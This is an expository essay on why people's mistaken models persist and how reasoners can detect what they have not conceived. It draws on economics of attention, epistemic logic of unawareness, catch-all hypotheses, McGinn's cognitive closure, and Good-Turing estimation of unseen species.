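People sometimes notice things that would be irrelevant if their models were correct. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) provides a mathematical framework for working out when this happens. The framework assumes that all the relevant data are available, including the results of choices the person did not make, which removes the most obvious obstacle to discovering an error. It also assumes that attention takes almost no effort, and a person who attended to everything would eventually discover the error.

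The person in their framework ignores data only if her model implies that they cannot improve her decisions. At each point she asks which action is best, and she need not notice anything beyond what answers that question. She gives up her model if the data she has noticed become overwhelmingly more probable under an alternative, which is usually the truth. More exactly, her error is unstable if there is some chance that the ratio

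P(noticed data | her model) / P(noticed data | the truth)

falls towards zero as the data accumulate. Otherwise it is stable.

Their main example is a cold medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of colds clear up quickly with or without it. A patient is sure that only 20 percent clear up quickly without it. A quick recovery is worth $50 to her, and the medicine costs $10.

1. She doesn't know how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of her recoveries when she takes it. She correctly learns that 60 percent are quick.
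2. She believes the medicine raises her chances by 40 percentage points, which is worth $20 per cold. So she keeps buying it.
3. An acquaintance never takes the medicine and recovers just as quickly. The patient could learn from this, but she thinks she already knows what happens without the medicine, so she doesn't keep count.
4. Everything she does keep count of agrees with her model. She wastes $10 on every cold for the rest of her life.

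Now suppose she is less sure, and thinks the rate of quick recovery without medicine is either 20 or 50 percent. If it is 50, the medicine is worth only $5 and she should stop buying it. This gives her a reason, which she lacked when she was surer, to count the acquaintance's recoveries. She finds that 60 percent are quick, which fits neither possibility. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning, because she discovers a fault in her model while trying to answer a question within it.

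A larger loss from being wrong doesn't necessarily help a reasoner notice the error. If quick recovery were worth $500, the confident patient would want the medicine even more, but she would be no more interested in untreated colds. She uses her model to judge what information is worth, so the true loss from the error has no effect on her attention. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for any error of the kind they study, there is some situation in which the error is stable even though it lowers the reasoner's payoff.

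Their results also suggest that leaving out a relevant variable is a mistake that tends to last longer than including an irrelevant one. Someone who doesn't realise that antibiotics help with only some infections will not keep track of which infection she had each time she took them, whereas someone who wrongly thinks a remedy may work better for some people than for others will, in the right circumstances, compare them and find no difference. Similarly, someone who expects a miracle cure for baldness will eventually notice from her continued purchases that it has not worked. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a real case of an omitted variable among Indonesian seaweed farmers, who had plenty of experience from which to learn the best pod size but did not treat size as important.

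The framework exaggerates how much people can ignore. Its inventors admit that anyone would notice a mushroom cloud on the horizon, whatever their model. But they argue that most errors show up only as a mismatch in frequencies over a long period, in which no single event is striking. The patient could notice each of her acquaintance's quick recoveries without realising that they add up to 60 percent.

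### Why fresh eyes help

Uncertainty gives people a reason to look, so someone who knows less can be more likely to find a mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues illustrate this with a bagel seller based on a real business that the economist Steven Levitt studied. The seller produced sensible quantities but charged the wrong prices for years, even though Levitt could find the mistake in the seller's own records.

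In a version with invented numbers, the seller can charge $1 or $2 and has 100 potential customers a day. For simplicity, the bagels cost nothing to make.

| | Buyers at $1 | Buyers at $2 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller expects in a weak market | 60 | 20 | $1 |
| What the seller expects in a strong market | 80 | 60 | $2 |
| The truth | 60 | 40 | $2 |

The seller knows that the market is weak, charges $1 and sells 60 bagels a day, exactly as expected. The records include occasional days at $2, perhaps when flour was expensive, but the seller has no reason to study them.

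A consultant shares the seller's mistaken beliefs about weak and strong markets but doesn't know which kind this is. To find out, the consultant compares sales at both prices. The figures of 60 and 40 fit neither row, so both possibilities must be wrong. The consultant found the error by investigating a question the seller already had the right answer to. But a consultant who looked only at sales at $1 would correctly conclude that the market was weak, agree with the seller, and miss the error.

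Better records would not have helped the seller. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that a stable error remains stable even if the person can consult the entire history at any time. Handing the decision to someone else, or to an algorithm that shares the seller's model, can make the problem worse, because a seller who only receives the recommended price doesn't see the sales figures that might have revealed the error.

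### Comparing a model with a rival

The patient and the seller never compare their models with another one. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021) studies people who do. Each of them uses one model to make decisions but keeps a rival in mind, and switches when the rival has made the data sufficiently more probable, for example by a factor of ten. At that threshold, the gambler would switch after four flips if her rival model was that the coin nearly always alternates. But she would first have to think of that model, and Kyle Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives suggests that this is often the hard part.

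Ba shows that some false models can survive a comparison even with the truth. This requires a situation in which three things hold.

1. The person's actions are the best ones according to their beliefs.
2. Those beliefs correctly predict the results of those actions, although they may be wrong about other actions.
3. There is some chance that the person will settle into those actions for good.

An investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market keeps out of it. The pessimist's predictions about a savings account are correct, so a true model of the stock market would explain the investor's experience no better. An extreme optimist buys shares, sees the returns and gradually learns the truth. Ba finds that a false model that can survive against one correct rival can survive against any rival, provided the person starts with sufficiently firm beliefs. Considering more rivals isn't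 a complete remedy, because with no limit on their number, some rival may fit chance patterns in the data so well that a person abandons even a true model.

### The cobra bounty and the sunrise ritual

Unlike the patient with the cold, who ignores data that exist, the pessimist never produces the data that would matter. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) analyse the pessimist's problem for beliefs about cause and effect. They define a steady state as a situation in which a person takes the best action according to their beliefs and the result gives them no reason to change those beliefs. The person then repeats the action forever.

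One of their examples is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Each sunrise is consistent with this belief, but also with the truth that the sun rises anyway. Only a morning without the ritual would distinguish the two, and the tribe believes that would be a disaster. Like surveyors who never leave their own part of a cylinder, the tribe could continue forever without observing anything that contradicts its model.

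In their other example, a story from colonial India, a governor paid a bounty for dead cobras to reduce the cobra population. People began to breed cobras for the money, some escaped, and the population grew. The governor's model had no variable for breeding. He was no more open-minded than the tribe, but he learned of his mistake because the action his false model recommended happened to have a result that the model ruled out.

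Every hypothesis the governor considered gave the result a probability of zero, so he cannot use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs without dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues handle this by giving each person a second set of beliefs to use after seeing evidence that the first set had ruled out. In the cobra example, they assume that the governor's second set contains the true model, so they explain how he detects that something is missing but not how he would identify it.

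When results are partly random, a person's beliefs and choices may never settle. Suppose she can press a left or a right button, and each pays out half the time. She considers only two hypotheses, that the left button pays 75 percent of the time and the right 50 percent, or the reverse. If she keeps pressing the right button, it pays half the time, which convinces her that the left one is better. She then switches to the left button, which also pays half the time, so she eventually switches back, and this cycle repeats forever. No single payout contradicts her beliefs. Her constant changes of mind are a sign that she is missing a hypothesis, but her reasoning doesn't treat them as evidence.

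Halpern and colleagues also consider a person who suspects that her models are incomplete without knowing how. She can't assign a probability to a hypothesis she hasn't thought of, but she can guess two other numbers. One is the chance, ξ, that an action will produce evidence none of her models can explain. The other is the value, v*, of making such a discovery. An action is then worth

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its value if nothing inexplicable happens).

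Suppose the tribe values a day with a sunrise at 9, after subtracting the effort of the ritual, and a day without one at 0. They discount each successive day by a factor of 0.9, so performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If their model is right and they skip the ritual once, they lose today's 9 and are left with 81. If they think an inexplicable result would be worth 171, they should skip the ritual once when the chance of that result is above 10 percent.

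That is a high threshold for people content with their lives, and Halpern and colleagues note that unknown possibilities become attractive mainly when the known options are poor. The larger difficulty is choosing ξ and v*. The tribe's experience offers little guidance, because the ritual has never produced a surprise.

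## Knowing that there is something one has not conceived

In Halpern, Piermont and Vierø's example, the tribe would try a morning without its ritual only if it suspected that its model was missing something. Since the late 1980s, economists and logicians who study unawareness have asked whether a reasoner can know that its model is incomplete, not just suspect it. A person is unaware of a possibility, rather than uncertain about it, when they don't have it in mind at all.

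### The dog that did not bark

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes realizes it is a clue that a dog did nothing during the night. A police inspector had the same information but missed its significance. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) use a version with Holmes and Watson in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. A house has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at dogs. One night both are silent. Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson infers nothing.

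Economists describe such cases with states and events. A state is a full description of one way things might be. The three states here are a human intruder (a), a dog intruder (b) and no intruder (c). An event is a set of states, so {a, b} is the event that something got in. The model also lists which states Watson considers possible in each state.

- In a, the dog barks, so he considers only a possible.
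- In b, the cat howls, so he considers only b possible.
- In c, he hears nothing, draws no conclusion and considers all three possible.

Watson knows an event if it holds in every state he considers possible. K(E) is the set of states in which he knows E, so K({a}) = {a}.

In state c, the dog is silent and Watson does not know whether there was a human intruder. Most people in his position would at least know that they didn't know. Watson does not, because he still considers state a possible, and in a the dog would have barked, so he would know there was an intruder. If he had noticed that he didn't know, he could have ruled out a, as Holmes did. It seems not to have crossed his mind that the dog would have barked at an intruder. Several economists therefore took this kind of failure, not knowing that one does not know, as a mark of unawareness.

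Unawareness cannot be defined as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, gives the example of an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is a fraud. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. But he is obviously aware of the possibility that it is profitable.

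Under a stricter test, Watson is unaware of an event only if he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on without end. He is then unaware of {a} only in state c, so the event "Watson is unaware of {a}" is {c}. But he is aware of {c}, because he doesn't know {c} in any state and so always knows that he doesn't know it. On the silent night, then, he has in mind his own unawareness of a human intruder without having a human intruder in mind, which makes no sense.

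### A proof that nobody is unaware of anything

Dekel and colleagues proved that this difficulty extends beyond Watson. Let U(E) be the set of states in which a person is unaware of E, and Ω the set of all states. They made three assumptions about unawareness.

- **Plausibility.** If she is unaware of an event, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- **KU introspection.** She never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
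- **AU introspection.** If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They added necessitation, the standard assumption that she always knows Ω. This means she knows anything true in every state, such as "it is raining or it is not".

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, gives the proof in one line, where ⊆ means "lies within", ¬ means "the states outside" and ∅ is the empty set:

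U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

1. Suppose that in some state she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of E.
2. By plausibility, she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of E.
3. By KU introspection, she never knows that she is unaware of E. So "she doesn't know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
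4. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that she doesn't know Ω. But by necessitation she always does. So there is no such state, and she is never unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation is not enough to avoid the problem. If a person's knowledge respects implication (monotonicity), then being unaware of one event means she knows nothing at all, because if she knew any event, she would also have to know Ω. Dekel and colleagues also tried a much milder assumption, that anyone who is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains". Under that assumption, a person who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event.

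They traced the trouble to using a state as both the economist's description of how things might be and the person's own. Someone who has never thought of rain should have descriptions that don't mention rain, but an ordinary model gives her the economist's descriptions, which may mention it.

### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to give people poorer descriptions. Schipper, Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier did this in 2006, and Schipper's survey gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce the value by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might raise it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit.

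The model has four separate sets of states. The richest set describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, two describe one each, and the poorest describes neither. Whatever the true state, the owner considers only two states possible, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit". In both, the buyer considers only states in the poorest set, so the owner knows the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. The owner thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, while the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120, so both would find a price of $100 acceptable.

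The proof fails at step 3. In the rich states, it is true that the owner doesn't know he is unaware of the innovation. In the states he considers possible, this statement is neither true nor false, because those states cannot describe the innovation. The statement is therefore not true in every state, and the owner can fail to know it while knowing plenty about the lawsuit.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that ordinary states are enough to model unawareness. The proof requires the three assumptions about unawareness to hold in every state, but the arguments for them concern only the situations an economist wants to describe. A model also needs states that only represent what people consider possible. For example, if a coin lands heads and somebody doesn't know it, the model must include a state in which it landed tails.

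They apply this to step 2, where an unaware person doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of E. To represent this, the model must include a state that she considers possible and in which she knows that she is unaware of E. KU introspection fails in that state, but the state is only part of the description of her mind. Their example has four states but is meant to describe only state 1.

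| In state | She considers possible | She lumps together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 and 3 |

She is unaware of an event if it separates states that she lumps together, so in state 1 she is unaware of {2}. All three assumptions about unawareness hold in state 1, and she always knows Ω.

In state 1 she also knows that she is unaware of something, because in each of the four states she is unaware of some event. But there is no particular event that she knows she is unaware of. Such an event would have to separate states 2, 3 and 4 from one another. That is impossible, because each state is either inside an event or outside it, so at least two of the three must be on the same side.

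Fritz and Lederman prove that, even with this defence, the ordinary model fails if being aware of an event means being aware of its opposite, and being aware of "E and F" means being aware of both E and F.

1. Suppose she is aware of some event E. The set E is the same as "E and Ω", so she is aware of Ω.
2. The opposite of Ω is the empty set, so she is aware of that too.
3. For any event F, the empty set is the same as "the empty set and F". So she is aware of F, whatever F is.

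They reply that awareness of events doesn't work this way. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" describes the same empty event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", so a person can conceive of that event without the concept of a black hole. This reply is reasonable if people are aware of events. But if they are aware of sentences, the assumption about "and" is hard to deny, since anyone who understands "P and Q" normally understands P. Holliday also treats awareness as awareness of events, and avoids the original theorem by slightly weakening one of its axioms.

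### Rathke on knowing everything

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, does without a separate notion of unawareness and makes only two assumptions about knowledge. The first is truth, meaning that a person can know an event only in states where it holds, so K(E) ⊆ E. The second is monotonicity. Rathke does not assume necessitation, so there may be states in which the person doesn't know Ω. These states make up the event ¬K(Ω), that she lacks knowledge of the whole state space. Rathke proves that she never knows this event:

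1. By truth, K(¬K(Ω)) lies within ¬K(Ω).
2. Since ¬K(Ω) lies within Ω, monotonicity puts K(¬K(Ω)) within K(Ω) as well. No state is in both K(Ω) and ¬K(Ω), so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty.

If ¬K(Ω) is empty, the reasoner lacks nothing, but K(¬K(Ω)) is empty in that case too. Rathke concludes that she cannot tell whether she knows everything, because introspection gives the same result either way. Necessitation would have made ¬K(Ω) empty by assumption.

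A person can learn that her earlier knowledge was incomplete and still be unable to tell whether anything remains to be learned. Suppose there are four states, and a person can at first take in only states 1 and 2, so that what she knows of any event is the part of it within {1, 2}. The event that she lacks knowledge of the whole is then {3, 4}. If she later becomes able to take in state 3 as well, then in state 3 she knows that her earlier knowledge was incomplete. The event that she still lacks knowledge of the whole is {4}, and she knows nothing of it. She would be in the same position if there were no state 4, so she can't tell whether state 3 was the last thing she had to learn.

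Rathke's result is narrower than it sounds. By monotonicity, an agent who knows any event also knows Ω, so in any state outside K(Ω) she knows nothing. The proof therefore covers two cases. An agent who knows nothing cannot know that she lacks knowledge, and an agent who knows Ω cannot truly know that she doesn't know it. Knowing Ω is also much less than knowing everything in the ordinary sense. Watson, for example, knows Ω in every state, but on the silent night he doesn't know whether anyone broke in.

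### Knowing that something escapes you

A family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist knows that she is unaware of some things that could help and that the oncologist is aware of them, but she cannot say what they are. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, built a logic for this kind of knowledge.

They started from a 1988 system by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which gives each person a list of the sentences they are aware of in each state. A person implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state they consider possible, and explicitly knows it if it is also on their list. Schipper finds implicit knowledge alone hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it.

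Halpern and Rêgo added the phrases "for every sentence" and "there is a sentence". If X means "the doctor explicitly knows" and A means "the doctor is aware of", then the doctor's knowledge is X(∃x)(not Ax), or "the doctor explicitly knows that there is a sentence the doctor is not aware of". As with Rescher's formulas, moving (∃x) to the front would turn this into knowledge about a particular sentence.

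In one example, an investor and a broker both know that the NASDAQ index will probably rise tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's list doesn't include the sentence about Amazon, but does include "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not". Since that sentence is true in every state the investor considers possible, the investor explicitly knows it.

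Rathke's agent cannot know that there is something it has not conceived, because Rathke's K applies to events and every trivial truth is the same event, Ω. An agent who does not know one trivial truth therefore knows none of them, and knows nothing else either. Halpern and Rêgo's investor can know that the NASDAQ will either rise or not, yet not know that Amazon will either announce higher earnings or not, because these are different sentences. Sentences are not essential, because Fritz and Lederman's four-state example contains only events, yet the person in it knows that she is unaware of something. Both models separate awareness from knowledge, so a person can lack a concept and still know a great deal, including that she lacks one.

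In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo (2009) repaired a defect in the 2006 logic. Under the usual assumptions about awareness, that logic did not allow a person to be unsure whether she was aware of everything. All states had the same sentences, so a person who was unaware of a sentence was unaware of it in every state she considered possible, and therefore knew that she was unaware of something. In the revised logic, different states can have different languages. Suppose a person is aware only of the statement p. She considers possible one state whose language contains only p and another whose language also contains q, which to her is only a label for something she does not understand. She is then unsure whether she is aware of everything.

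The logic shows that such knowledge is coherent but not how anyone acquires it. Whoever builds the model decides which states the person considers possible, and could even make her know that nothing is missing by giving her only states without extra sentences. In the examples, the knowledge comes from other people. In *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, Schipper (2022) recalls attending economics seminars in Bonn as an undergraduate. The speakers' statements made no sense to him but evidently did to others, so he realised that he was unaware of many things. He shows that people can know in this way that there may be something they are unaware of, even when all the standard assumptions about unawareness hold in a layered model like the one for the lawsuit.

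### Deciding with a catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson suggest how someone who knows or suspects that something is missing could take it into account. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the necessary scale, and even people who study it say that its side effects are mostly unknown. Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to the usual decision table for possibilities that a policy-maker cannot yet describe. The table below follows theirs, with invented values for the outcomes.

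| | It would work as planned | It would cause severe smog | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | 40 | unknown |
| Refrain | 30 | 30 | unknown |

Deploying is better in both of the columns the policy-maker can describe. Suppose she gives the three columns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The first two columns then contribute 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 to the expected advantage of deploying. If she maximises expected value and still refrains, she must think deploying is worse than refraining by more than 450 in the third column, because 0.1 × 450 = 45. Her caution is consistent with standard decision theory, and other people can infer from it how bad she expects the unknown to be.

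Steele and Stefánsson call the extra column a subjective catch-all. It stands for a broad class of possibilities that a person suspects and may later be able to describe, not for everything she has missed. A person who suspects nothing, like the conservationist with her moth, has no such column. Steele and Stefánsson think people should expect to discover new possibilities when a situation is new or unusually complex, or resembles ones that have surprised them before.

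The catch-all column covers only expansion, the discovery of a possibility incompatible with all the known ones. Awareness can also grow by refinement, when a known possibility turns out to have several versions. "It would cause severe smog" might divide into smog with no other effects and smog with some further damage that nobody can yet specify. The policy-maker can treat that damage as a smaller catch-all within the smog column. But if she suspects that every column would divide according to some property she has never thought of, she has no fully described outcome to compare the rest with, and her choices no longer reveal what she expects.

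In 2017, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory of choice for people who expect their awareness to grow. Schipper observes that it too essentially relies on a catch-all. Theories of this kind connect people's choices to their expectations, but don't show that those expectations are reasonable. The 10 percent probability in the example has to come from outside the theory, as did the chance ξ of an inexplicable result in Halpern, Piermont and Vierø's formula.

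Updating a catch-all is harder still. Suppose the gambler with the alternating coin adds the hypothesis "something else" and gives it a probability of 1 percent. To apply Bayes' rule, she must decide how probable her 100 flips are if something else is true. Her original model gives that exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 10³¹. If she assumes that "something else" makes every sequence equally likely, the probability of the catch-all rises to only 7.5 percent. If she assumes that it gives an alternating sequence a one in a million chance, the catch-all becomes practically certain. Nothing in the hypothesis favours either assumption, so the catch-all will help her only if she already has some idea of what to look for.

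Many philosophers have concluded that catch-all hypotheses are defective and that standard Bayesianism, which requires them, needs changing. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends standard Bayesianism. Someone who receives a wrapped book may be able to think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably something else. Physicists who know how many past theories have failed may likewise have good reason to expect that the true theory is one nobody has formulated.

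Ordinary hypotheses can also be as obscure as a catch-all. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand neither any better than "some other theory". De Canson therefore denies that catch-alls pose a special problem. The argument is convincing for the probability that something is missing, because information about the giver or the history of physics bears directly on that probability. It is less convincing for the gambler, who needs to know what a missing hypothesis predicts.

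The two sides also describe discovery differently. De Canson treats growing awareness as drawing finer distinctions. Suppose the recipient of the book gives novels 50 percent, poetry 30 and "other" 20. When she first hears of short stories, she might split the 20 percent into 15 for short stories and 5 for anything else, leaving novels and poetry unchanged. Without a catch-all, she might start with 60 percent for novels and 40 for poetry, and would then have to lower both to make room for short stories.

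Karni and Vierø's earlier work contains a rule, known as Reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to mind. The rule says that the ratios between the old possibilities should stay the same. If someone gives novels 60 percent and poetry 40, then thinks of short stories and gives them 50 percent, novels should fall to 30 and poetry to 20. Steele and Stefánsson are among those who reject the rule, and an example suggests one reason. Suppose a conservationist gives odds of nine to one that a moth will eat a cactus. If it then occurs to her that the moth might prefer native plants, she should probably become less confident that it will eat the cactus at all, and the ratio should change.

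### McGinn on consciousness

The doctor and the book's recipient lack concepts that other people have. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that there is something no human can conceive, and that we can recognise this. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

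McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces consciousness, and that humans are closed to P, meaning that our minds cannot grasp it. We could look for P by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows us pains and colours but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain shows us cells and signals, and McGinn doubts that any concept we introduced to explain those would lead us to consciousness. He also argues that to understand how a bat's brain produces its experiences, we would have to understand what it is like to perceive by echo, and he thinks that we cannot.

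To explain how a mind could recognise a limit on what it can conceive, McGinn imagines one whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain the things that atoms explain. But it might notice that these things needed explaining, and remain puzzled by them forever. McGinn takes our deep and lasting bafflement about consciousness as a sign that we are in the same position. Kant similarly treated reason's dissatisfaction as a sign of its limits. A reasoner with a complete model would lack both kinds of evidence.

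An obvious objection is that anyone who can pose a question must have the concepts to answer it. We understand "brain", "consciousness" and "explain", and we can refer to P, the property that explains how the brain produces consciousness, so it seems odd to say that P is beyond our concepts. The usual reply is that we can describe a thing without grasping it. Caesar could have referred to the tungsten in a sword by speaking of "whatever metals are in this sword", without having the concept of tungsten. Similarly, a person can use the label "P", like q in Halpern and Rêgo's revised logic, without knowing what it stands for.

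This reply shows that closure is possible, but McGinn also needs evidence that it is real and permanent. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects that his arguments concern only how psychologically hard it would be for us to grasp the right answer. People can discover, write down and test a theory that is impossible to picture. Many physicists would say this of quantum mechanics.

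McGinn admits that a long history of failure is suggestive rather than conclusive. He cites John Locke, who concluded in the seventeenth century that human minds would never understand the nature of matter, including what makes things solid. McGinn says it now looks as though Locke was wrong. Chemists, likewise, eventually formed the concept of tungsten. Bafflement can be good evidence that we lack a concept, but it feels the same whether we can never form the concept or just haven't formed it yet.

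## Estimating how many species have not been seen

McGinn took humanity's long bafflement about consciousness as a sign that we lack a concept. Biologists looking for signs of unseen species can count the species that appear only once in a collection. If there are many, other species probably remain unseen, and statisticians can estimate how many of them a further search would find.

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), who retell the story in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, note that the question seems impossible because Corbet's table has no column for species caught zero times. In Fisher, Corbet and Williams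 (1943), *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, Fisher wrote that "by itself the collection gives no indication" of how many species are absent from it. He answered Corbet's question by assuming a particular mathematical pattern in how common the species were. Good and Toulmin (1956) later found a formula that doesn't need this assumption.

### Why the signs alternate

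The formula assumes that each species turns up at random, at its own steady rate, and that the second period resembles the first.

1. Suppose a species turns up λ times in two years on average. The chance of catching it exactly x times is then e^(−λ) × λˣ/x!, which statisticians call the Poisson distribution.
2. To discover the species in the second period, Corbet must miss it in the first, which has a chance of e^(−λ), and catch it at least once in the second, which has a chance of 1 − e^(−λ).
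3. The second of these chances equals λ − λ²/2! + λ³/3! − … Multiplying each term by e^(−λ) gives the chance of catching the species exactly once in the first period, minus the chance of catching it twice, plus the chance of catching it three times, and so on.
4. Now add this up over every species in Malaya. The chances of catching each one exactly once add up to the expected number of species caught once. Corbet's best estimate of that number is 118, the number he actually caught once. The same goes for 74, 44 and the rest.
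5. The expected number of new species is therefore 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − … = 75.

For a species with λ = 1, step 2 gives 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.233, and the series gives 0.368 − 0.184 + 0.061 − 0.015 + 0.003 = 0.233. The estimate doesn't require knowing λ for any species, or how many species there are, because the totals in step 4 already account for both.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* gives the estimate a standard error of 22.4, so the true figure could easily be 55 or 95. Fisher's method gives about 79. Corbet's table stops at 24 specimens because he stopped collecting every butterfly of a species once he had that many. The cutoff hardly matters, since he was very unlikely to have missed a species that common. Nobody reported any new trapping results, so the prediction remained untested.

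### The Good-Turing rule

A simpler question is whether the very next butterfly will be a new species. The Good-Turing rule puts the chance at about

number of species seen exactly once / number of items in the sample.

I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited some of the ideas to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague at Bletchley Park.

1. Take a sample of N items, add the next one, and treat all N + 1 as a single batch.
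2. The last item is a new kind only if nothing else in the batch is of the same kind. In other words, it must be a singleton, a kind that occurs once in the batch.
3. If the order of the items is random, each was equally likely to come last. So the chance that the last item is new equals the expected share of singletons in the batch.
4. One extra item makes little difference to a large sample, so the share of singletons in the first N items is a good estimate.

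Orlitsky and colleagues illustrate such counts with the letters of "bananas". Two of the seven letters, b and s, occur once, so the rule gives a chance of 2/7 that the next letter will be new. Singletons are informative because the collector would have missed each of them if one catch had gone differently, whereas a species caught five times would still be in the collection if any one specimen were lost.

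The obvious alternative, estimating each species' probability by its share of the sample, gives every unseen species a probability of zero, as Gale and Sampson point out. This is the same mistake as leaving a hypothesis out of a Bayesian model.

According to R Documentation's *corbet*, Corbet's collection had 9,031 butterflies of 620 species. The rule therefore gives the next butterfly a 118/9,031, or 1.3 percent, chance of being a new species. This is probably a little high for the next butterfly he would see, because he had stopped collecting the common species. If the chance stayed at 1.3 percent for another 9,031 butterflies, he would find 118 new species. But the chance falls as he finds new species, and the later terms in the longer formula, −74 + 44 − 24 and so on, correct for that.

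The rule also gives a probability for "something else" based on data, which the theories of unawareness lacked. Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, observes that people have very few guidelines for forming beliefs when they don't know all the possibilities, and suggests looking to biologists' methods for ideas.

### A test on Shakespeare

The same arithmetic applies to an author's vocabulary, with words in place of species. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) applied it to Shakespeare's known works, which contain 884,647 words. Of the 31,534 different words, 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. From these figures they estimated that a second body of work of the same size would contain about 11,430 different words not found in the first.

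In November 1985 the scholar Gary Taylor announced that a 429-word poem in Oxford's Bodleian Library, beginning "Shall I die?", was by Shakespeare. By the Good-Turing rule, each word has a 14,376/884,647 chance of being new, or 1.6 percent, so the poem should have about 429 × 0.01625 = 6.97 new words. It has nine, and if new words turn up independently, nine or more would occur by chance about 27 percent of the time. Any number from 3 to 12 would be unsurprising.

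This agreement is weak evidence for the rule because experts dispute who wrote the poem. One of the new words, "scanty", appears nowhere else in English before 1660, nearly half a century after Shakespeare's death, according to Time's *Shall I Die?* A month after Taylor's announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Yale Discovery Adds to Controversy Over Work's Authenticity* reported that a curator had found a second, unsigned copy. Most experts now consider the attribution to Shakespeare wrong or doubtful.

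According to *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, Thisted and Efron ran several tests on the poem's rare words and concluded that it was "consistent with the hypothesis of Shakespearean authorship". *The Claremont Shakespeare Clinic* adds that comparable poems by Donne, Marlowe and Jonson failed the tests. But these results don't rule out another poet with habits similar to Shakespeare's.

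The prediction assumed that the rule works and that Shakespeare wrote the poem. If he did, the nine new words mildly support the rule. If someone else wrote it, the rule came close on a text to which it did not apply, and the result mainly shows that counting new words cannot distinguish Shakespeare from the real author. One observation cannot test the two assumptions separately, which is an example of the problem Duhem described.

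### Predicting far beyond the sample

For a second search t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species caught x times by tˣ. With t = ½, it predicts 45 new species for one more year in Malaya. With t = 2, or four more years of trapping, each of the three species that Corbet caught 24 times is multiplied by 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. Chance variations in the counts, which are harmless when t is 1, then dominate the result, and the formula predicts minus 29 million new species.

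Cutting the series off early doesn't reliably help, because the answer depends too much on where one stops. Efron and Thisted used a smoother version of the formula. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that this amounts to averaging over random stopping points, so that many of the errors cancel. They proved that methods of this kind can make predictions for a new sample larger than the original by a factor of up to a constant times log n, where n is the number of observations in the original. They also proved that no method can do substantially better for every possible population. Increasing the original sample from a thousand observations to a million only doubles this factor.

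Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, developed a method with better guarantees for this middle distance and tested it on text of undisputed authorship. The method used about 1,000 words drawn at random from *Hamlet* to predict how many new words would appear in another 2,000. Its 95 percent prediction intervals contained the right number 94.7 percent of the time. This is a much cleaner test than the poem. However, drawing words at random guarantees that the first sample is typical of the second, whereas a real author's next work may differ from the earlier ones.

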